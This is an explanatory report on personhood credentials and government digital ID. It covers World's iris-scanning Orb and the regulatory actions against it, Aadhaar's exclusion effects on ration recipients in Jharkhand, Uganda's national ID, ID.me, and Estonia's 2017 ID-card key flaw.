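An issuer that does not want to depend on passports can use biometrics instead. A phone that unlocks with its owner's face only compares the face in front of it with the one it has stored. An issuer that promises one credential per person has a harder job, because it must compare each newcomer with everyone already enrolled.

A camera photographs the eye, and software turns the iris pattern into a long string of ones and zeros called the iris code. Two photographs of the same eye always differ slightly, so the software counts the positions at which two codes differ and declares a match if the count falls below a threshold. Comparing ordinary hashes would not work, because a hash changes completely if the input changes at all.

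Two strangers' codes sometimes differ by less than the threshold by chance. Suppose this happens with probability f and N people have enrolled. The system compares a newcomer with all N, so the expected number of false matches is N × f. With ten million people enrolled and f at one in a billion, that is 0.01, so the system wrongly refuses about 1% of newcomers. These figures are illustrative and do not describe any real system.

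| People enrolled | Expected false matches per newcomer | Newcomers wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.01 | about 1% |
| 100 million | 0.1 | about 10% |
| 1 billion | 1 | about 63% |

The last column uses the formula 1 − e^(−N × f), which counts a newcomer with two or more false matches as one refused person. While enrolling its first ten million people, this system would wrongly refuse about N² × f / 2 of them, or 50,000. Doubling the enrolment would quadruple that number. To wrongly refuse only 1% of newcomers once eight billion people are enrolled, the false-match rate would have to be about one in 800 billion.

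The issuer can raise the threshold for declaring a match, which reduces false matches and so wrongly excludes fewer new applicants. But then someone who has already enrolled may pass as a new person because of a poor photograph and get a second credential.

An honest person whom the system refuses will struggle to appeal, because to the issuer she looks exactly like someone trying to enrol twice, and she can't change her eyes. She would need other evidence, such as a passport, which the scheme was meant to make unnecessary. Matching can also fail for someone who did enrol, as when a reader for Aadhaar, India's national ID, does not recognise her worn fingerprints.

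### World's Orb and what it keeps

World, which launched in July 2023 as Worldcoin, has tried this in more countries than any other project described here. Altman founded it with Alex Blania through the company Tools for Humanity, and a foundation looks after the protocol. *A Landscape Survey of Private Digital Credentials* (Larkin and DiResta, 2026) explains how World enrols people. A newcomer visits an Orb, a device built to photograph the irises and check that a living person is present. World asks for no name or document, though users can add a passport later. Those who pass receive a credential called World ID and a free allocation of World's token.

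World's foundation at first stored people's iris codes as plain text in a database. In January 2026 Tools for Humanity described its newer methods in a letter to Spain's data protection agency (AEPD), which the agency printed in its *Advertencia* (2026). The company said it had published the Orb's hardware design and moved users' biometric data onto their own phones, and that it now checks for duplicates using what it calls Anonymized Multi-Party Computation.

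The general technique splits a secret among several organisations. Suppose one part of Ana's iris code is the number 42. Software picks a random number, say 917, for one organisation and gives −875 to another. Neither number reveals anything alone, but they add up to 42. The organisations can then use their numbers to calculate how closely a newcomer's code resembles Ana's, and disclose only whether the two match.

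A thief who broke into one organisation would get useless numbers, but the organisations could rebuild everyone's codes by combining their fragments. A buyer should therefore ask who holds the fragments and whether one company or government could put pressure on all the holders.

To recognise a person who comes back, the system must keep something derived from every enrolled eye, whatever cryptography it uses. This conflicts with the right to erasure in European law. If World deleted every trace of Ana, she could visit an Orb again and collect a second World ID. Any issuer that checks uniqueness by biometrics has the same problem. World argues that the data it keeps is anonymous, and so no longer Ana's personal data.

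### Bavaria: iris codes in plain text

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), one authority usually takes the lead on a company that operates in several member states. BayLDA, the Bavarian data protection authority, leads on World because Tools for Humanity has its European headquarters in Bavaria. In its press release of 19 December 2024, BayLDA (2024) traced its investigation back to spring 2023, when World was preparing to launch. The decision came 17 months after the launch.

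In its published decision, BayLDA (2025) reprimanded the foundation for storing iris codes as plain text from 24 July 2023 to 14 May 2024, which broke the GDPR's security rules. It also gave the foundation a week after the decision became final to erase the iris codes it had collected up to 13 December 2024. According to ID Tech Wire, World also had to set up a proper deletion procedure within a month and get explicit consent for some of its processing. BayLDA used its powers to reprimand, to restrict and to order changes, but not its power to fine.

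World appealed, saying that the decision dealt with outdated technology and that it had already stopped storing iris codes and deleted the old ones, according to Coinspeaker's *German Regulator Orders World App to Delete All Biometric Data, Firm Appeals*. If that is right, the erasure order has little effect on World. But that does not excuse the nearly ten months of plain-text storage, because people cannot replace an iris as they can a leaked password.

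### Spain: an emergency stop and a warning

On 6 March 2024, Spain's data protection agency, the AEPD, acted against World without waiting for Bavaria's regulator. It used an emergency clause of the GDPR that lets a national authority act alone for up to three months. The order, AEPD's *Acuerdo de adopción de medida provisional*, cites complaints that World had scanned minors and had not made clear that it was collecting biometric data. People who wanted to withdraw consent were told only to delete the app. One complainant said the online deletion form required a code that always arrived after it had expired. The AEPD added that nobody had shown that World needed biometrics at all.

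The AEPD ordered Tools for Humanity to stop scanning in Spain immediately, block the data it had already collected there, and confirm within 72 hours that it had complied. The company sued and accused the AEPD of getting around the GDPR's established procedures, as Biometric Update's *Worldcoin fights Spanish regulator's ban in court* reports. The complaint had some basis, since Bavaria was the lead authority, but the GDPR's emergency clause exists for such exceptions. Spain's National Court, the Audiencia Nacional (2024), refused to suspend the order because it gave more weight to the public's interest in data protection than to the company's mainly economic interest. In June the two sides agreed to a truce until Bavaria decided.

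World planned to return with a new location in Barcelona in February 2026, and offered to replace its tokens there with benefits such as digital subscriptions. The AEPD responded with a formal warning on 13 February. PPC Land (2026) notes that the warning was neither a fine nor a finding that World had broken the law. Three days later the AEPD announced that World had postponed the relaunch, according to MLex's *'Tools for Humanity' Spanish relaunch postponed due to privacy concerns, DPA says* (2026).

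In its warning, the AEPD challenges World's claim of anonymity. It reasons that an iris code seems to be biometric data because its purpose is to show that a person is unique and has not enrolled before. It also doubts that storing data on a phone gives users full control, since they can access it only through the company's app. It found that World's impact assessments had not settled whether the processing was necessary and proportionate, a test that includes looking for an alternative without biometrics. The AEPD considers checking a person against data on their own device often less intrusive than identifying one person among many, which World has to do.

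The AEPD seems to have the better argument about what the system does, because the system must recognise a person to refuse them a second credential. World can fairly reply that its system recognises people without knowing their names, and that no single holder of the fragments can read a code. The agency has also been strict with other companies. It fined Yoti, a British firm that matches selfies to identity documents, €950,000, and Yoti is withdrawing its ID app from Spain during its appeal (Burt (2026), in *Yoti withdrawing ID app from Spain to avoid undermining biometric security*).

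Some systems verify people without iris scans, but they are small. Larkin and DiResta describe BrightID, which relies on a person's connections to other users or on a video meeting with a host. By February 2026 its largest partner, Gitcoin, had 32,447 users with BrightID verification. Proof of Humanity has a little over 20,000 members, who must publicly post a video of themselves and get an existing member to vouch for them. This requirement may be worse for privacy than the Orb.

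### Colombia: a permanent shutdown

Colombia's regulator, the Superintendence of Industry and Commerce, went further than the European authorities. On 3 October 2025, less than two months after World had opened its largest store yet in Bogotá, the regulator ordered World to close its Colombian operations immediately and permanently. According to OlarteMoure's *Sanction for collecting biometric data without consent*, the regulator found that World had offered money for iris scans without obtaining informed consent or adequately protecting the data. It also ordered World to delete all the biometric data it had collected and banned it from processing Colombians' personal data.

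Colombia's October order against Worldcoin was only a first-instance decision (Knobloch, *Data protection violation*). The regulator made it final in July 2026 and warned that the ruling binds any foreign firm that processes Colombians' data (Moss, 2026, *Colombia Confirms the Permanent Shutdown of Worldcoin's Iris-Scanning Operation*).

World's usual defence, that it no longer holds readable iris codes, does not address the issue of consent in the Colombian case. Even if the data is encrypted, a person who needs the money may agree to a scan without caring what happens to it. The non-token rewards that World proposed for Spain would address this better, though a free subscription is still an incentive to agree.

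Regulators in other countries have acted too. According to CriptoFácil, Argentine authorities fined World more than 194 million pesos for abusive practices and poor protection of biometric data, and Ecuador opened an inquiry. Larkin and DiResta mention Thailand, Kenya and the Philippines among the countries that have disputed World's claims about deletion or blocked its rollout.

A shutdown also harms the services that rely on the issuer. A Colombian website that had accepted only World ID would have lost its way of telling people apart, and its users would have lost their credentials. Even a site that trusts one issuer therefore has a practical reason to accept a second.

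### World in December 2026

World remains active in many other countries and is raising money. At the end of 2025 it reported nearly 38 million users, of whom 17,827,388 had passed the Orb's check. In 2026 it was still claiming nearly 18 million verified people, now across 160 countries. Those verified people are about 0.2% of the world's population, so a shop that required a World ID from every customer would turn nearly all of them away.

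Companies have signed up more readily than ordinary people. Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026) says World has struggled to persuade everyday users, but lists Zoom, Tinder, DocuSign, Okta and Shopify among its partners. The World Foundation raised $52.5 million in July, according to PYMNTS's *World Foundation Raises $52 Million as AI Drives Demand for ID Solutions* (2026). In October World launched a product for banks. Its design partners included two investment firms, Bain Capital and VanEck Funds, but World named no bank that was using the product (Abrams, *World launches World ID suite for banks*, 2026).

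That month it also made its World ID app available for download in more than 150 countries. Users still have to find an Orb to prove they are unique, so the app alone is not a personhood credential (EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* (2026)).

World also offers a way to link agents to verified people, as Adler and colleagues described. The Defiant's *World Launches AgentKit to Let AI Agents Carry Proof of Human Backing* reports that a verified person can delegate a World ID to an agent, which can then prove that a unique human backs it. AgentKit works with x402, a payment protocol for agents from Coinbase and Cloudflare. According to Unchained, it supports agents including Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. The user connects the proof through a web interface, generates an API key (a secret string that software uses to log in) and links the agent.

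With AgentKit, a shop could offer one discount per person, however many agents each person sends. But a thief who copied Ana's API key might be able to send agents that appear to have her backing. Buyers should ask how quickly she can cancel the key and how soon shops would notice.

In a 2026 upgrade, World introduced ways to replace and recover keys. This reduces the damage from lost phones, but a thief who can present the evidence World accepts for recovery could take over someone else's account.

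### Humanity Protocol: how many of the IDs are people?

Humanity Protocol, a Hong Kong company, checks palms instead of eyes. A phone scans the palm print, then a special infrared camera reads the veins. Larkin and DiResta report that the company has claimed more than eight million Human IDs. In leaked audio from June 2025, its founder, Terence Kwok, put the number at nine million, said quite a lot were bots, and estimated that about a million belonged to verified people. He later confirmed to a news site that just under one million were verifiably human.

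Larkin and DiResta calculate that nearly 88% of the network could be bots. That is an upper limit, since an ID without a completed check may belong to a real person who never finished enrolling. Even so, the case shows that an issuer's total can be many times the number of people it has checked. A relying party should ask what each ID holder had to do, whether the credential shows it, and whether an outsider has audited the count. World reports its verified people separately from its app users, but it is the source of both figures.

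### ID.me and the US tax service

ID.me, an American company, matches a selfie to an official document and then vouches for the person's name, age or other details. It keeps the documents and face data in a central database and gives the service requesting the check only the details it asks for. That service often learns who the user is, so this is ordinary identity checking rather than a personhood credential as Adler and colleagues define it.

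In November 2021 the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) announced that taxpayers would soon need an ID.me account to use its website. People who objected to giving a private firm a scan of their face could not switch to another tax agency. In January 2022 ID.me's founder, Blake Hall, said the company compared each selfie only with the same person's document. Days later he acknowledged that it also searched new selfies against a collection of stored faces to catch repeat enrolments, a one-against-many search that produces more false matches as more people enrol.

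Members of Congress from both parties objected, and on 7 February 2022 the IRS said it would move away from face recognition for these accounts. Later that month it offered taxpayers a live video interview instead. Such interviews had sometimes left people waiting for hours when ID.me ran checks for state unemployment offices.

ID.me kept working for the government after the dispute. Larkin and DiResta report that the company claims more than 157 million users, nearly nine times World's verified total, and that its customers include 21 federal agencies, still including the IRS. World pays people to enrol, while many of ID.me's users sign up because an agency requires an account. A private issuer with a government contract can therefore have much of the state's power to compel people without answering to voters. The IRS changed course because politicians pressured the agency, and taxpayers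 had no similar way to pressure the company.

### Which issuers people say they prefer

Ide and Sharma (2025), in *Personhood Credentials*, asked people whom they would trust to issue these credentials. They first compared existing schemes, including World ID and several national IDs, then interviewed people online and asked them to sketch how a system should work. The preprint reports 23 interviews, while the slides for their talk, *Verifying Humanness*, give 27 participants for the interviews and design sessions together. Participants trusted governments most overall, but their preferences changed with the setting.

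| Setting | Preferred issuer | Reasons participants gave |
|---|---|---|
| Government services | National or local government | It is familiar and could respond if something went wrong |
| Social media | Private company under oversight | A government issuer would add surveillance |
| Health and financial claims | Nonprofit under government oversight, or a regulated company in the industry | These balance trust with flexibility and answer to regulators |

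The sample is far too small to show how common any of these views is, and the participants were talking about systems that most people have never used. One participant trusted banks as issuers because they believed a US health privacy law regulates banks, but this may be a mistake, since that law mainly covers health care providers and insurers. Some participants preferred to stay with email because they at least knew what information email services keep.

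The answers fit Adler and colleagues' case for several issuers, since no single kind of issuer was acceptable to these participants in every setting. A social network that accepted only a government credential would drive away people like the participant who did not want another layer of surveillance to log in to Instagram. But these are stated preferences, and ID.me's numbers suggest that many people will enrol with whichever issuer a service they need requires.

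## Government digital ID: who gets left out

ID.me reached more than 157 million users partly because agencies such as the IRS asked for it. A government with its own ID system can go further by requiring the same ID for food, medicine and pensions. This gives nearly everyone a strong reason to enrol, which helps services that rely on the ID. But a person who can't enrol, or whose fingerprint the scanner doesn't recognise, may lose several services at once and has no other state to turn to.

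### How Aadhaar enrols and checks people

Aadhaar is a 12-digit number that the Unique Identification Authority of India (UIDAI), a government body, has issued to more than 1.3 billion people since 2010. Applicants give their name, date of birth, sex and address at an enrolment centre, where staff photograph their face and scan ten fingers and both irises. Before issuing a number, UIDAI compares the scans with those of everyone already enrolled. This search can produce false matches, as World's does.

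The everyday check compares one person with one record. Suppose a widow in Jharkhand, a poor state in eastern India, goes to collect her subsidised rice:

1. The shopkeeper looks up her ration card on a machine with a fingerprint reader. Officials must already have linked the card to the Aadhaar number of somebody in her household.
2. She presses a finger on the reader, and the machine sends the encrypted scan and her number to UIDAI's central database.
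3. UIDAI's software compares the scan with the prints stored under that number and returns yes or no.
4. If the answer is yes, the machine records the sale and the shopkeeper hands over the rice.

A farm worker can go home without rice because nobody linked her ration card to her digital ID, because decades of work have worn her fingerprints smooth, or because the village has no phone signal that day. Even a successful ID check shows only that she was in the shop, not how much rice she got.

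### The Jharkhand trial

India's ration system sells or gives grain to hundreds of millions of people through local shops, but some of the grain never reaches them. A dealer can commit identity fraud by collecting rations for people who don't exist or never came, or quantity fraud by recording 25 kg and handing over 22. Fingerprint checks should stop identity fraud but don't directly prevent quantity fraud.

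*Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2025) studies the introduction of identity checks in Jharkhand. In ten districts with about 15 million beneficiaries, the state randomly chose 87 of 132 sub-districts to get the machines in 2016, and the other 45 served as the comparison group until 2017. The researchers surveyed nearly 4,000 households in three rounds and measured leakage as the difference between the grain the state had sent out and the grain households said they had received.

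Requiring fingerprints did not reduce leakage. The state sent out about as much grain as before, and the average household received about as much. Most of the theft probably came from dealers giving households less grain than they were owed, which is just as easy after a successful fingerprint match. The cost of collecting rations, counting fares and lost working time, rose by about 17%.

The average also hid a loss for the roughly 23% of households that had no Aadhaar number linked to their ration card when the machines arrived. The value of their rations fell by 10% on average. Some of these households managed to link a card or find a way around the rule, while others got nothing.

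### What happened when the state used the records

In July 2017 Jharkhand began using the machines' records to decide how much grain to send each shop, a step called reconciliation. Suppose a shop's customers are entitled to 10,000 kg a month and the machine has recorded sales of 8,000 kg. The shop should have 2,000 kg left, so the state sends only 8,000 kg the next month. If the dealer sold the missing 2,000 kg on the black market, the shop has only 8,000 kg for customers who are owed 10,000 kg. The same shortage occurs if an honest dealer gave out the 2,000 kg by hand while the machine was down and never entered it.

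Leakage then fell sharply, but 22% to 34% of the cut in grain, depending on the area, came out of what beneficiaries received, because dealers passed part of their losses on to them. The state suspended reconciliation after a few months of complaints. Muralidharan and colleagues estimate that 1.5 to 2 million legitimate beneficiaries lost access to their rations at some point during the reforms. That estimate includes both people who missed a single month and people who lost access permanently, so it doesn't show how many families went hungry for long.

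In *Balancing corruption and exclusion*, published in Ideas for India, the economist Jean Drèze and co-authors objected to how the researchers had presented these results. They argued that summaries in the press and online gave the impression of experimental proof that leakage had fallen after fingerprint checks came in. They were right that the experiment had not shown this. Leakage fell after reconciliation, which the state started everywhere at once, so the evidence for its effect is a before-and-after comparison. That comparison is still fairly convincing, because leakage dropped just when the state changed how it supplied the shops. The order of events matters for the design of similar systems, because checking people's identity did not reduce leakage until the state acted on the data, and acting on the data took food from people who had done nothing wrong.

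### The savings claims

India's central government justifies Aadhaar as a way to get money and food to the people they are meant for, without middlemen taking a share. In July 2026 it reported that it had linked 99.7% of ration cards to Aadhaar and put electronic sales machines in 99.8% of ration shops, according to Kashmir Life's *Centre Says 99.7 Per Cent PDS Ration Cards Aadhaar-Linked*. India has roughly 200 million ration cards, so the unlinked 0.3% would be about 600,000 households. The government also usually counts a card as linked if one household member's Aadhaar number is on it, even when the others have none.

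In 2025 the Indian government publicised an estimate that linked IDs and direct payments had saved 3.48 trillion rupees, about $40 billion, more than half of it in food. Such totals depend heavily on what counts as a saving. Officials can record the whole value of a cancelled ration card as money saved, whether the card belonged to an invented person or to a family that had not managed to link it to an ID. When Muralidharan's team traced a sample of cards that Jharkhand had cancelled, nearly nine in ten belonged to real households, though some of those households may have moved away or stopped qualifying.

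The national auditor found a different flaw in the savings claimed from paying the cooking gas subsidy into bank accounts. The subsidy bill had fallen by about 233 billion rupees, but the auditor attributed 92% of the fall to cheaper gas on world markets.

The harm to people is also hard to establish. In September 2017, an 11-year-old girl, Santoshi Kumari, died in Jharkhand's Simdega district after her family lost its ration card because it was not linked to Aadhaar. Her mother said she starved, but officials said she had malaria.

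### What a 2% failure rate can mean

Officials usually describe the reliability of an identity check with a single number, which doesn't show whether the same people fail each time. Suppose 1,000 villagers each collect rations once a month, and the check wrongly refuses 2% of them every month. If the failures fall at random, about 215 people will be refused at least once in a year (1 − 0.98^12, or 21.5%). If the same people fail every time because their fingerprints are too worn to read, 20 people are refused every month and the other 980 never are.

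| In a village of 1,000 | Failures fall at random | The same people always fail |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals each month | 20 | 20 |
| Refusals in a year | 240 | 240 |
| People refused at least once | about 215 | 20 |
| People refused more than once | about 23 | 20 |
| People refused in all 12 months | practically none | 20 |

The monthly report would be identical in both villages, with 20 refusals out of 1,000 visits, or 2%. In the first village, someone who is refused can come back and will almost certainly succeed next time, while in the second, the same 20 people get no food all year.

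The failure rate can even fall as access gets worse. If those 20 people give up and stop coming, the machine records 980 visits and no failures. The figures never included people who didn't manage to enrol or link a card.

To tell whether identity checks fail people at random or keep failing the same people, an operator has to count failures by person instead of by visit. At a 2% monthly failure rate, about 8 in a million people would fail three months in a row if failures were random (0.02^3), and 20,000 in a million would if the same people always failed. Anyone buying an identity check from a government or a company can ask how many people failed three months in a row.

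India's failures lie between the two, but probably nearer the second village for older people and labourers. In 2017 Drèze and colleagues surveyed 900 households in 32 Jharkhand villages and found that the fingerprint rule especially excluded widows and older people. UIDAI's chief executive told the Supreme Court in 2018 that authentication for government services succeeded 88% of the time. He argued that a failed authentication need not mean a refusal, because the agency should have another way to serve the person. That is true in principle, but whether the person is served then depends on the shop offering that alternative.

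### Uganda: a security project that became a health requirement

Uganda introduced its national ID, Ndaga Muntu, in 2014. The minister in charge, a general, described it as a way to know where people were and an addition to the country's "arsenal of security weapons". OpenGlobalRights' *Human rights gateway or gatekeeper* explains that a 2015 law required institutions that provide public services to ask for an ID number or card. Ugandans had previously used voter cards, driving permits and even baptismal cards to get services, according to Global Press Journal. Public health centres began requiring the national ID in 2019.

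*Chased Away and Left to Die* (Cioffi, Kiira and colleagues, 2021), a report for the Center for Human Rights and Global Justice at New York University and two Ugandan organisations, investigated the effects of Uganda's digital ID. Over seven months, the researchers spoke with 459 people: 263 women and older people, most of whom had trouble with the ID; 162 health workers and administrators; and 34 local officials across six districts. While the researchers were at a health centre in Kayunga, a pregnant woman arrived bleeding, and staff told her they would not treat her without her card.

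Old people also had trouble enrolling. CHRGJ describes fingerprint scanners that could not read hands worn by manual labour, and a woman whose photograph the system supposedly could not take because of her grey hair. Errors in the record could be as harmful as missing records. Okye, an 88-year-old blind man with no birth certificate, was registered as nine years younger than he was, so he did not get the state's cash grant for older people, which starts at 80. Correcting an entry or replacing a card cost at least 50,000 shillings (about $14), or 20 days' income for somebody at Uganda's extreme poverty line.

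Cioffi and colleagues estimate that 23% to 33% of adults had no card, based on the number of cards issued and the projected adult population. An audit reported 12.7 million cards for 18.9 million adults in 2019, so 33% lacked one. The interior ministry reported 15.23 million for 19.7 million in 2020, which leaves 23%. Cioffi and colleagues warn that they cannot vouch for the government's data. The ministry had also printed about 3 million cards that nobody had yet received, so part of the gap was a delivery problem. The calculation does not show how many adults had a number but no card, who by law should still have been able to use services.

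For the old-age grant, the researchers report that registration failures or errors affected at least 50,000 people, about a quarter of the 197,700 Ugandans over 80. This figure comes from preliminary results of a government exercise, which senior officials described to them. The team sought out people who had run into trouble, so the interviews show what the rule could do to someone but not how often it did so. The health workers and officials who applied the rule did confirm the accounts, which makes them hard to dismiss as a few people's bad luck. The numbers are now several years old, and Uganda has since begun a mass renewal of cards.

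### Face scans and second documents, 2025 and 2026

India has partly dealt with worn fingerprints by scanning irises instead. In one district, officials put iris scanners in all 471 ration shops for older people and labourers whose fingerprints would not scan, according to the newspaper Punjabi Jagran (2026). But anyone who has had a lens fitted since enrolling must update their Aadhaar record before they can collect food. Eye operations are most common among older people, so the scanners won't work for some of the people they were meant to help until those people update their records.

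Face checks need only a phone with a camera, not a special reader. From July 2025 India required a face match before staff at village childcare centres could give pregnant women and new mothers their take-home rations, and the workers protested about poor connections and old phones. In September 2026 UIDAI released a toolkit that lets government departments, banks and payment firms build face checks into their own apps (IANS, *UIDAI launches Aadhaar Face Authentication SDK and Sandbox*, 2026). By the start of October it had also launched face authentication for ordinary rations, to prevent irregularities, according to the newspaper Patrika (2026). Face checks avoid the problem of worn fingerprints, but faces age, and a match can fail against an old photograph or in bad light. There is much less public evidence on face checks than on fingerprints, and no announcement gives the number of people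 who fail repeatedly.

Meanwhile, the list of things that require Aadhaar has grown. Since 1 October 2026, households have needed a biometric check to get subsidised cooking gas refills. Burt argues that this makes a nominally voluntary ID effectively mandatory (*Aadhaar biometrics rule for subsidies effectively makes India's digital ID mandatory*, 2026). Later that month, Delhi required Aadhaar for electricity subsidies, citing targeted delivery (Hindustan Times, *Aadhaar proof mandatory for Delhi power subsidy beneficiaries*, 2026).

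Rajiv Ranjan Singh, the minister whose ministry oversees village councils, has complained that Aadhaar is too easy to get. On 30 October he announced that people would need biometrics and a voter ID number for benefits under a new scheme (Choubey, 2026, *Voter ID cards, not Aadhaar, to access Panchayati Raj benefits now*). A week later he said that the voter card would supplement Aadhaar. By mid-November the government had issued no formal order, according to Nikhil Chauhan's opinionated but detailed article *The hidden cost of voter-ID link with welfare* (Governance Now, 2026).

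Chauhan concedes part of the minister's case, since by UIDAI's figures several states have had more Aadhaar numbers than people, and the agency has been slow to deactivate the numbers of people who have died. But the voter roll is a poor backstop. Election officials have removed about 130 million names in a nationwide revision. Many of those people had surely died or moved, but Chauhan writes that Muslims, women and the poor were prominent among them. Some people have already lost their food rations. In July 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear a plea about rations denied to people struck off the roll and told them to try the high court (Hindustan Times' *SC refuses to entertain plea against PDS denial to those excluded* (2026)). The high court can hear appeals, but the process is slow for people who need food this month.

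Adding a second ID document can reduce exclusion if the rule accepts either one, but can increase it if the rule requires both. Suppose 5% of people lack a working Aadhaar link and 5% lack a voter card, independently of each other. Requiring both would exclude 9.75% of people (1 − 0.95²), while accepting either would exclude 0.25% (0.05²). In reality the same people often lack both, which brings both figures closer to 5%.

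### Which remedies worked

The best evidence favours making the new check optional. Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2014), in *Building State Capacity*, studied an earlier reform in Andhra Pradesh, where the state paid wages and pensions through biometric smartcards. The trial randomised the rollout across 157 sub-districts with 19 million people. Payments became faster and more predictable, leakage in the public jobs programme fell by about 40%, and people did not lose access to the programmes. The state let people without a card keep collecting their money, and after two years only about half of the payments in the treated areas used biometrics. The smartcards also came with new staff who paid people in their own villages, so the optional rule doesn't explain all of the gains. Still, fraud fell in this trial without the exclusion found in Jharkhand.

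Making an ID scan optional only works if the person at the counter knows it is optional, because a shopkeeper who believes it is compulsory will turn away anyone who doesn't do it. In November 2026, the food department of Jammu and Kashmir announced that face authentication for rations was not compulsory, after confusion among cardholders (Kashmir Life's *Face Authentication Not Mandatory for Ration Collection in Jammu Kashmir, Govt Clarifies*).

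The next best remedy is to let a named person override the machine. In Andhra Pradesh's ration shops, a village revenue officer can approve a sale with their own fingerprint when a customer's fails. The customer gets food, and the system records who approved the sale, so an inspector can visit any officer who approves suspiciously many. This works only if the officer is there. A day labourer who has to make a second trip to find the officer loses a second day's pay.

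Manual fallback, which means accepting other documents or a paper register, is the cheapest remedy and the easiest to neglect. Jharkhand's rules allowed for exceptions during the trial, but people without a link still lost rations. India's newer rules are more explicit. On 14 October 2026 the social justice ministry issued rules on alternative documents and failed biometric checks, according to the Hindi daily Amar Ujala (2026). For one scholarship, the ministry promised that no child would lose support because of a failed authentication or a missing Aadhaar number, and that officials would check listed documents instead (The Indian Awaaz's *Govt makes Aadhaar mandatory for Children Scheme of PM CARES* (2026)). Governments can also add a fallback quickly under pressure. In 2021 Uganda's government said that only people with a national ID could get a Covid vaccine, but it accepted other documents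 after two of the organisations behind the CHRGJ report sued.

The state can easily limit fraud by dealers who claim failures that never happened, which is the usual objection to a manual fallback. In the village where 20 people always fail verification, it could allow up to 40 manual sales a month and inspect any shop that reaches the limit. A dishonest dealer could then steal at most 20 rations a month, or 2% of the village's supply, whereas 20 people would go hungry without a fallback.

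### What carries over to ID-backed agents

If shops begin to require a verified person behind every shopping agent, people whom the state has failed to enrol could be unable to use one. Larkin and DiResta found that several private issuers rely on government documents when they issue credentials, so a choice of such issuers would not help these people. World's iris scan avoids this problem, but only for people with an Orb, its scanning device, nearby.

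The repeated-failure problem would also carry over, and might be harder to notice. The widow in Jharkhand at least knows that the machine refused her. If a shop's software rejects Ana's credential, her agent may buy the kettle elsewhere at a higher price, and she may never learn that one in three shops refuses her. An agent provider could find such cases by counting refusals per customer, and buyers should ask for the same figure from Aadhaar.

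A website that deletes every account without a personhood credential could announce that it had removed millions of bots, much as officials in Jharkhand counted the ration cards cancelled during reconciliation as savings. The website would need to trace a sample of the deleted accounts to find out how many had belonged to people.

The comparison between fingerprint checks for rations in Jharkhand and credential checks for AI agents is weak in several ways. A missed ration can mean hunger, while a person whose agent fails can usually still buy the item on the shop's website themselves. A cryptographic key doesn't wear down like a fingertip, so an agent with a valid credential should pass nearly every time and can easily retry if it fails. The dealers in Jharkhand were also middlemen who could steal rations, which made both the fraud and the harm to customers worse.

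These differences matter less as agents become the normal way to do things. If a clinic, a landlord or a benefits office stops answering the phone and accepts bookings only through verified agents, someone without an ID is shut out, as people were at the ration shops. People who find forms hard to read may gain most from an agent, and some of them are the older and poorer people whom Aadhaar and Ndaga Muntu have served worst. The Andhra Pradesh result suggests that such services should keep a way in that needs neither an agent nor an ID, and count how many people use it.

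## Government digital ID: security, surveillance and the power to refuse

People whom the state has failed to enrol need a way to use services without a digital ID, and everyone needs one if the ID itself fails. Estonia came close to such a failure in 2017, after it had moved much of its public life onto a single chip card.

### The flaw in Estonia's ID cards

The chip in an Estonian ID card holds private keys. The holder puts the card in a reader, types a PIN, and can then log in to a website or sign a contract. Close to 5,000 public and private services relied on the card, according to the Estonian Information System Authority's *Estonia Offers Recommendations in the Light of eID Vulnerability* (2018), and most of them no longer accepted a visit in person or a handwritten signature instead.

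On 30 August 2017 an international team of researchers told the authority that the keys might be weak. Their work grew out of research by Petr Svenda at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic, according to The Parallax's *Trying to secure the 21st century ID card (Q&A)*. The cards used RSA, a kind of cryptography in which the chip multiplies two secret prime numbers and puts the result in the public key. Multiplying 53 by 61 to get 3,233 is easy, but finding 53 and 61 from 3,233 takes longer. When each prime has more than 300 digits, nobody can in practice work out the primes from their product.

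The primes have to be random, but key-making software from the German chipmaker Infineon built them from a formula to save time. Every prime it produced left one of a limited set of remainders when divided by a certain known number, so an attacker could try those remainders in turn. A correct guess reveals more than half of the prime's digits, and a method the mathematician Don Coppersmith published in 1996 finds the rest.

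The researchers estimated that breaking one key of the length Estonia used would take at most $20,000 to $40,000 of rented computing. Breaking them all would have cost over $15 billion, so mass fraud was implausible, but the cost of a single key was low for a criminal who wanted to sign as the director of a large company. Officials said they had no evidence of misuse, and Schneier (2017), in *Security Flaw in Estonian National ID Card*, guessed that the problem was worse than they admitted. The officials were probably right about the scale, but they could not have been sure, because a forged signature made with a correctly calculated key looks exactly like a real one.

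The authority first counted almost 750,000 affected cards, all issued since October 2014. Global Voices' *Identity Theft Risk Prompts Estonia to Block the Certificates* (2017) reported that the state blocked the certificates of 760,000 cards, and the authority reported 800,000 in its review the next year. Each figure equals more than half of Estonia's population of 1.3 million, though some cards belonged to e-residents, foreigners who hold an Estonian digital ID.

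Estonia could repair cards without replacing them. The chips also contained software for elliptic-curve keys, which Infineon's fault did not affect, and an update switched the cards to those keys, as Ars Technica's *Flaw crippling millions of crypto keys is worse than first disclosed* (2017) describes. Holders could install the update from any computer with an internet connection and a card reader. In early November the state suspended the certificates of cards that still had weak keys. It could lift a suspension after an update, whereas other countries revoked their certificates permanently. The authority concedes that Estonia would have suffered much more if the chips had not carried the elliptic-curve software. Mobile-ID, a separate credential that works through a phone's SIM card, did not have the flaw and kept working.

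Weak cards therefore stayed in use for two months after the warning. Chrome could block eMudhra's intermediates within hours because websites could turn to other authorities, but Estonia had no other issuer to send its citizens to.

### A state that is "merely a customer"

Infineon, not the government, wrote the defective software. The Swiss company Trub and its successor Gemalto manufactured the cards, and a private company owned by banks and a telecoms firm issued the certificates. According to Global Voices, Toomas Hendrik Ilves, Estonia's president until 2016, suggested that Gemalto was the real story, since it seemed to have learned of the flaw that February without telling its customers. The authority also complains that it heard nothing from its vendors and that the official warning channels between countries failed. It concludes that governments cannot fully fix technologies of which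 they are "merely a customer". At least a billion chips had the flaw, and Estonia's cards accounted for less than 0.1% of them.

A second fault came from the same supplier. The newspaper Postimees reported that Gemalto had set up the machines so that the keys for 74,581 cards were made outside the chip. A copy of such a key may remain outside the chip, and anyone who found it could log in as the cardholder without the card or the PIN. No such case came to light. The researcher Arnis Paršovs had warned the authority, but it did not believe him without proof, and confirming the fault took nearly 18 months. Estonia's police sued Gemalto for €152 million in 2018 and settled for €2.2 million in 2021.

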